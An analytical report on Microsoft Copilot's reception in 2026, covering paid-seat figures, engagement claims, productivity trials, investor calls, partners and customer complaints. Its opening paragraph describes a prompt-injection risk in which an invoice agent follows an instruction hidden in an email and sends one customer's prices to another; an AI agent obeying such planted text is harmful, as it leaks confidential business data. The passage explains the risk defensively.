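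Agent 365 helps with that, since an agent cannot leak a payroll file it cannot open. But permissions usually apply to one action at a time, and several harmless permissions can be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison described the worst combination in June 2025: an agent that can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages outside the company. The wholesaler's invoice agent does all three as part of its job. It could pass every check in Agent 365 and still follow an instruction in an email to send one customer's prices to another. Having an employee check and send the reminders would reduce this risk, but the agent would save less time.

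## How analysts, partners and customers responded

Companies were deciding whether to buy Copilot long before Nadella called it an operating system. On 28 January 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had sold 15 million paid Copilot seats and that businesses paid for more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats, which means about 3.3% of business users had the full Copilot. Nadella described the quarter as a record for new Copilot seats.

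### Paid seats, January to October

Microsoft gave a new total in each of the next two quarters, and then stopped.

| Investor call | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million Microsoft 365 seats |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| 29 April 2026 | More than 20 million | About 4.4% |
| 29 July 2026 | More than 30 million | About 6.7% |
| 28 October 2026 | No total given | Unknown |

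The later percentages are rough because Microsoft did not update the figure of 450 million on these calls, although Microsoft 365 kept growing by 5% or 6% a year.

Sales sped up in the spring. Microsoft added about 5 million seats between the January and April calls and about 10 million between April and July. In July Microsoft (2026) named some of the largest buyers, including NHS England (505,000 staff), the accounting firms EY (400,000) and KPMG (276,000), and the bank HSBC (200,000). Ten more had each bought at least 60,000 seats. Together these come to roughly 2 million seats, perhaps somewhat more, so most of the growth probably came from customers Microsoft did not name.

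Some of it may also have come from bundling. EY bought the E7 bundle, and Microsoft sold millions of E7 seats in its first two months. Nadella did not say whether the 30 million included these seats, but it probably did, since each comes with a Copilot licence. If so, a company that chose E7 mainly for its security tools would have added a Copilot seat for every employee it covered, including those who had not asked for one.

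On the October call, Tal Liani of Bank of America asked whether Microsoft had disclosed its Copilot numbers. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said it had not and had instead talked about "momentum in revenue and usage" (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Earlier in the call, Nadella had said that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold in a year, and that Volkswagen planned to give Copilot to over 330,000 employees.

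Microsoft may have left out the seat total because it now charges for part of Copilot by usage, so seats describe less of the business than they did in January. Hood also said that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated. But companies tend to publish a total that is rising fast, and without it investors could not tell whether seats were still growing as quickly as in the spring.

### What a seat measures

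A seat shows only that an employer has agreed to pay for a licence, not whether or how often the employee uses Copilot. Seat counts also leave out people who use the basic Copilot Chat that comes with Microsoft 365. In January, Nadella said there were "multiples more" of these users than paid seats.

In July he offered a measure closer to use. Microsoft describes usage as "high usage" when more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month, and he said that customers now reached this level within days of deployment, compared with months a year earlier. The threshold is low, since a company with 1,000 users would meet it if 801 of them each asked Copilot one question in a month.

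Another July figure is more relevant to the operating-system claim. The number of large companies giving Copilot to most of their office workers had grown by nearly 75% in three months. People can hardly treat Copilot as the place where work starts if most of their colleagues don't have it. Nadella did not give the number of companies, though, so the increase could have been from about 40 to 70 or from about 400 to 700.

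The October figures have the same gap. Daily users were up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and people were automating almost twice as many tasks as in July. This is fast growth, and daily use is a much stricter measure than monthly use. But the growth could come from existing customers using Copilot more often, from new customers or from both. The missing seat total would have helped show which. Microsoft had also begun merging the consumer and business apps in August, and Nadella did not say whether the count of daily users included people with personal accounts or the free version.

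### Engagement "on par with Outlook and Teams"

Microsoft's boldest claim about Copilot use came in April, when it told investors that weekly engagement had reached the same level as Outlook, its email program (Microsoft, 2026). By July, Nadella was saying that "average weekly engagement" was on par with both Outlook and Teams. Both times he presented this as part of a record "usage intensity". Because the comparison is weekly, it doesn't show that people use Copilot as much as email on a given day.

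He did not define engagement. It could mean the number of days someone opens the program, the number of things they do in it or the time they spend there, and these measures would give very different results. Someone who asks Copilot one question and reads email for two hours every workday uses both programs five days a week, but spends far more time on email.

The average also depends on whose use is counted. If all 150 people in an office use Outlook every working day, and the ten who have Copilot use it just as often, average engagement per user is the same for both products, but Outlook has 15 times as many users. In July, the ratio of Microsoft 365 seats to paid Copilot seats was about the same.

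Even on this narrow reading, the comparison would be good news for Microsoft. New software often fails because people try it twice and forget about it, whereas people who return to Copilot as regularly as they check their email have formed a habit. The near doubling of conversations per user in a year supports this. But the habit is limited to the minority who have a licence, and Nadella's claim is about work in general.

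Microsoft's satisfaction scores should also be read with caution. They doubled over the three quarters to July and had risen by nearly another 20% by October, but Microsoft did not publish the scores themselves. They may have started low, since customers had complained in the summer of 2025 that Copilot was buggy.

### Does Copilot save time?

Several large trials have tried to answer this, including three in Britain's public sector. In June 2025 the Government Digital Service reported on a three-month trial with 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. These self-reported savings may be too high, because people can easily remember how quickly Copilot wrote a summary but forget how long they spent checking it.

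The Department for Business and Trade ran a more detailed evaluation, with 1,000 licences over the last three months of 2024. Most of its staff were satisfied with Copilot. The evaluators also compared people's performance on particular tasks with and without it. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better, made PowerPoint slides faster but worse, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. Only small numbers of people did the timed tasks, so the results for individual tasks are less certain than the overall finding that the benefit depended heavily on the task.

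A third British figure comes from an NHS trial of Copilot involving more than 30,000 staff at 90 organisations. Nadella told investors in July that staff had saved an average of 43 minutes a day, and that NHS England was rolling Copilot out as a result. Forty-three minutes is almost a tenth of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, a very large effect for an assistant that mainly drafts and summarises. Nadella did not explain how the trial had measured the savings.

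The study with the strongest design is a 2025 academic experiment by Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton. They followed more than 7,000 office workers at dozens of companies for six months. They assigned Copilot at random and used records of what people did in their programs, which reduced the usual distortions from enthusiasm and faulty memory. Regular users spent noticeably less time on email and finished documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. The study is not fully independent, because Stanton works at Harvard Business School but the other three worked for Microsoft.

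The researchers concluded that people had changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they read email, but not those that needed other people's agreement. Jha had made a similar point in 2023, when he told customers to equip a whole department at once.

#### Why small savings have not settled the matter

If an employee costs $40 an hour, a $30 monthly Copilot licence pays for itself if it saves 45 minutes a month. The civil servants thought they saved that much in two days. Yet only 7% of Microsoft 365 seats have Copilot, which suggests that employers doubt such estimates or can't turn the saved time into money.

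Companies have reasons to hesitate. The 26 minutes saved each day usually come in small pieces, such as two minutes on an email and five on a set of notes, so an employer cannot easily use them to answer more customers or hire fewer people. Some companies also have to tidy up their file permissions first, or have decided that only certain jobs need the tool.

#### How far the trials apply to the new agents

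All four trials tested Copilot as a helper that responded to requests, using models from 2023 to 2025, before Cowork, Autopilot and Code existed. The models have improved a great deal since then, so today's Copilot would very likely save more time on the same tasks. The poor result in Excel is probably the most outdated, because Microsoft brought in Anthropic's models partly to fix that weakness.

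A fair trial of an agent would also count the time people spend reviewing its work and making any later corrections. A researcher can time the whole exchange when Copilot drafts an email, because the user sees the draft at once. But if Cowork spends an hour on a board report, the saving depends on how long a person takes to check it and what happens if they miss an error.

The experiment's result on meetings is the most useful for judging Microsoft's plans, because Autopilot and Workspaces target the shared routines that Copilot had failed to change, such as chasing updates and keeping one list of open problems. If they work, they could save much more time than quicker email, but a team would first have to agree to use them.

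### Investors

Investors have mainly wanted to know whether Microsoft's spending on AI will pay off. *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026) reported in July that the shares rose about 9% in after-hours trading, to $426.03. Michael J. Wolf, who runs the advisory firm Activate Consulting, thought the company was "winning on both fronts", meaning selling computing to other businesses and charging for the AI in its own programs. Bryan Hayes, an investment strategist at Zacks Investment Research, said that for the first time in three quarters the market seemed willing to accept that the spending was "buying something real". Both were commenting on the whole company, of which Copilot is one part.

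Microsoft's shares rose again after the October results. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) put Azure's 48% growth in the headline.

Nadella tried out his phrase on investors during that October call, almost three weeks before Ignite, telling them, "We think of Copilot as the new OS for work." He later extended the idea to Dynamics 365. Seven financial analysts then asked about Azure's growth, profit margins, the mix of AI models and how Microsoft would raise money, but none asked what he meant by the phrase.

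Only two of the seven, Liani and Brad Reback of the investment bank Stifel, asked about Copilot for office work. Liani's question was about the seat total. Reback noted that revenue had grown strongly when GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, began charging by usage, and he asked whether office customers would follow as quickly or need a lot of persuading. Nadella expected the change to be faster in coding because programmers were used to paying that way. Hood agreed that it would be "a slower move outside of coding", but found the early signs encouraging. The number of Copilot customers using paid credits had grown by more than 75% in the quarter.

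Results for the office business were mixed. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release shows revenue from Microsoft 365's commercial cloud services up 17%. This beat the company's expectations, which Hood credited to GitHub Copilot, the Copilot for programmers. She also said that sales of the older E3 subscription and of standalone products had been weaker than planned, while the sales force was learning to sell E7, Copilot and usage-based services alongside them.

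The transcript page lists the shares at $523.88, a price from some time after the call and about 23% above the July price. Both jumps in the price followed quarterly results in which Azure was the main news, so it would be a mistake to credit the slogan with any of the rise.

### Industry analysts after the keynote

Hinchcliffe published one of the first long responses, on 18 November. He took Microsoft's ambitions very seriously but thought the company had placed "its biggest bet beneath Copilot", in Microsoft IQ, which would make that layer more important than the Copilot app. His advice about delegation and control is sensible and would hold even if nobody called Copilot an operating system, though his firm sells research to the chief information officers he advises and so benefits when they face a big decision.

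On the same day, Office Watch looked at what readers could use. It found that only two of the week's 215 features, Home and Office in Copilot, had really arrived for people who work in Word, Excel and Outlook. The site sells books about Office, so it has little to gain from telling readers to wait.

The two responses are compatible, since Hinchcliffe describes Microsoft's goal and Office Watch describes how much of it customers could use in November. Neither treats the app as a new foundation for computing. When Microsoft first showed the redesign in September, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (Foley, 2026) likewise described one app with a "tabbed user interface" that gave access to several AI modes. Foley's employer sells advice on negotiating with Microsoft, which gives it a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's slogans.

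### Resellers and administrators

Microsoft has about 500,000 partners, many of which install its software and help customers when it fails. The outage affected them before they heard the slogan. Millward reported on the day of the keynote that the outage had sent partners "scrambling" to keep their clients in business.

In interviews before Ignite, two partners described what their customers were buying. Kevin Rogers leads the data practice at Trace3, a large California firm. He said customers wanted help assessing the AI features of data platforms such as Microsoft Fabric, and that his firm's strength was knowing where the data is stored in fields like health care and finance. Most of this slow work has to happen before an agent can answer a question correctly.

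Wayne Roye, who runs the New York reseller Troinet, told CRN that he saw more value in building AI systems for customers than in customising specialised agents for each organisation (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He said a good system solves a repetitive problem with the same measurable outcome "every single time". That standard is demanding for Cowork or Autopilot, which work out their own steps and may take different ones next month. The standard also suits resellers, which can sell a repeatable solution to many customers.

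Partners also have reason to watch Microsoft Frontier Co., which Microsoft launched in July. It will place 6,000 engineers and industry experts inside customers' organisations to build AI systems with them. In October, Hood named it as one way to teach customers when to rely on their licence and when to pay for usage. Resellers told CRN that they teach customers this too. Microsoft will probably concentrate on very large customers and leave small ones to the partners, but both could approach mid-sized customers.

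#### A billing change, postponed

Microsoft made a concession to administrators at smaller firms before Ignite. It had planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for Copilot Business on 2 November, but postponed the change to 1 December and added a default cap of 4,000 credits per user per month. Customers can change the cap, and resellers can set it to zero to turn the billing off.

The cap limits a firm's bill, but it is high. At the list price of one cent per credit, 4,000 credits cost $40, almost twice the $21 licence. A firm of 100 people that kept the default setting could owe up to $4,000 a month on top of its $2,100 in licences. Most would owe far less, because most employees use few credits, but a small firm would still benefit from setting its own limit.

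### Customers on stage and off

Microsoft itself put forward most of the customers publicly associated with Copilot. BlackRock, for example, sent an executive to the keynote and is on Nadella's October list of E7 buyers. The list is useful evidence that these companies bought the product, but a company that has just spent millions on a product and accepted an invitation to its launch is unlikely to criticise it there.

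Many of the biggest buyers also earn money from Microsoft's software. Accenture was Microsoft's largest Copilot customer in April, and KPMG, EY, Capgemini, HCLTech, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro are on the lists from July and October. All eight advise other companies on technology or install it for them, and using Copilot themselves helps them sell that work. Because a seat may be worth more to them than to a manufacturer, Volkswagen, Bayer and the British tax authority are better signs of ordinary demand.

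Customers who spoke for themselves were more specific and less flattering. Michelin's engineers tested automatic model selection, apparently in GitHub Copilot, before switching it off by default. The best example is the British trade department, which paid for its licences and published its own evaluation. It reported both satisfied users and no proven gain in productivity. Customers have little reason to present such mixed results at a supplier's conference.

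These judgements all predate the November claim. Three weeks after the keynote, companies outside the Frontier program had barely had time to try Home and Office in Copilot and could not yet use Autopilot, Workspaces or Code, so a quick opinion from them would be more about the slogan than the software. Renewals will be better evidence of what customers think. Employers that signed yearly contracts in the rush of April to June 2026 will have to decide in spring 2027 whether to pay again, and for how many people.

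### Four complaints and Microsoft's answers

Price is the oldest complaint. Nadella responds that Microsoft keeps improving the subscription at the same price by adding new models, and that customers should pay for usage only where an agent does valuable work. "We don't want them to overbuy one thing," he told Reback. His first point is fair, since $30 buys far more than it did in 2023. But the second means that customers now have to judge which work is worth the credits. Microsoft offers engineers and sales staff to help them do this, which suggests that many customers find it hard.

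At Ignite, after the outage of 12 November, Nadella admitted that Microsoft had a reliability problem and promised to work on it. Two weeks before the outage, he had already told investors that his engineers were "very hard at work on reliability" at GitHub, where traffic from AI agents was growing so fast that Microsoft was rebuilding the underlying system. The causes were different, but office software could face the same problem as GitHub. Agents work faster than people and can run around the clock, so if they become common in Microsoft 365, its servers will have to carry much more traffic.

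Microsoft answered the complaint about confusing names by merging its apps under the single name Copilot. This helps employees, who now have one icon to look for, but is less helpful to anyone trying to follow the business. On the July call, Nadella gave figures for Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Dragon Copilot, which writes up doctors' notes. In the passage about GitHub, he said that "Copilot revenue" had accelerated by over 60%. The name "Frontier" has become nearly as confusing. It now refers to an early-access program, an engineering organisation and the "ecosystem" that was the theme of the keynote.

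The last complaint is that people never asked for AI in their Office programs. Microsoft made small concessions, such as letting users hide the floating Copilot button. But in April it expanded Copilot's role by making Agent Mode, in which Copilot edits the file directly, the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Nadella cited rising satisfaction among subscribers to support the decision.

Those scores may well be accurate, but people who dislike Copilot tend to stop using it, and a survey of its users would not reach them. In the same month, Microsoft also stopped employees without a full licence from using Copilot in the Office programs, though some had found it useful. To find out what its own staff think, an employer could ask those who have a licence but haven't opened Copilot for a month.
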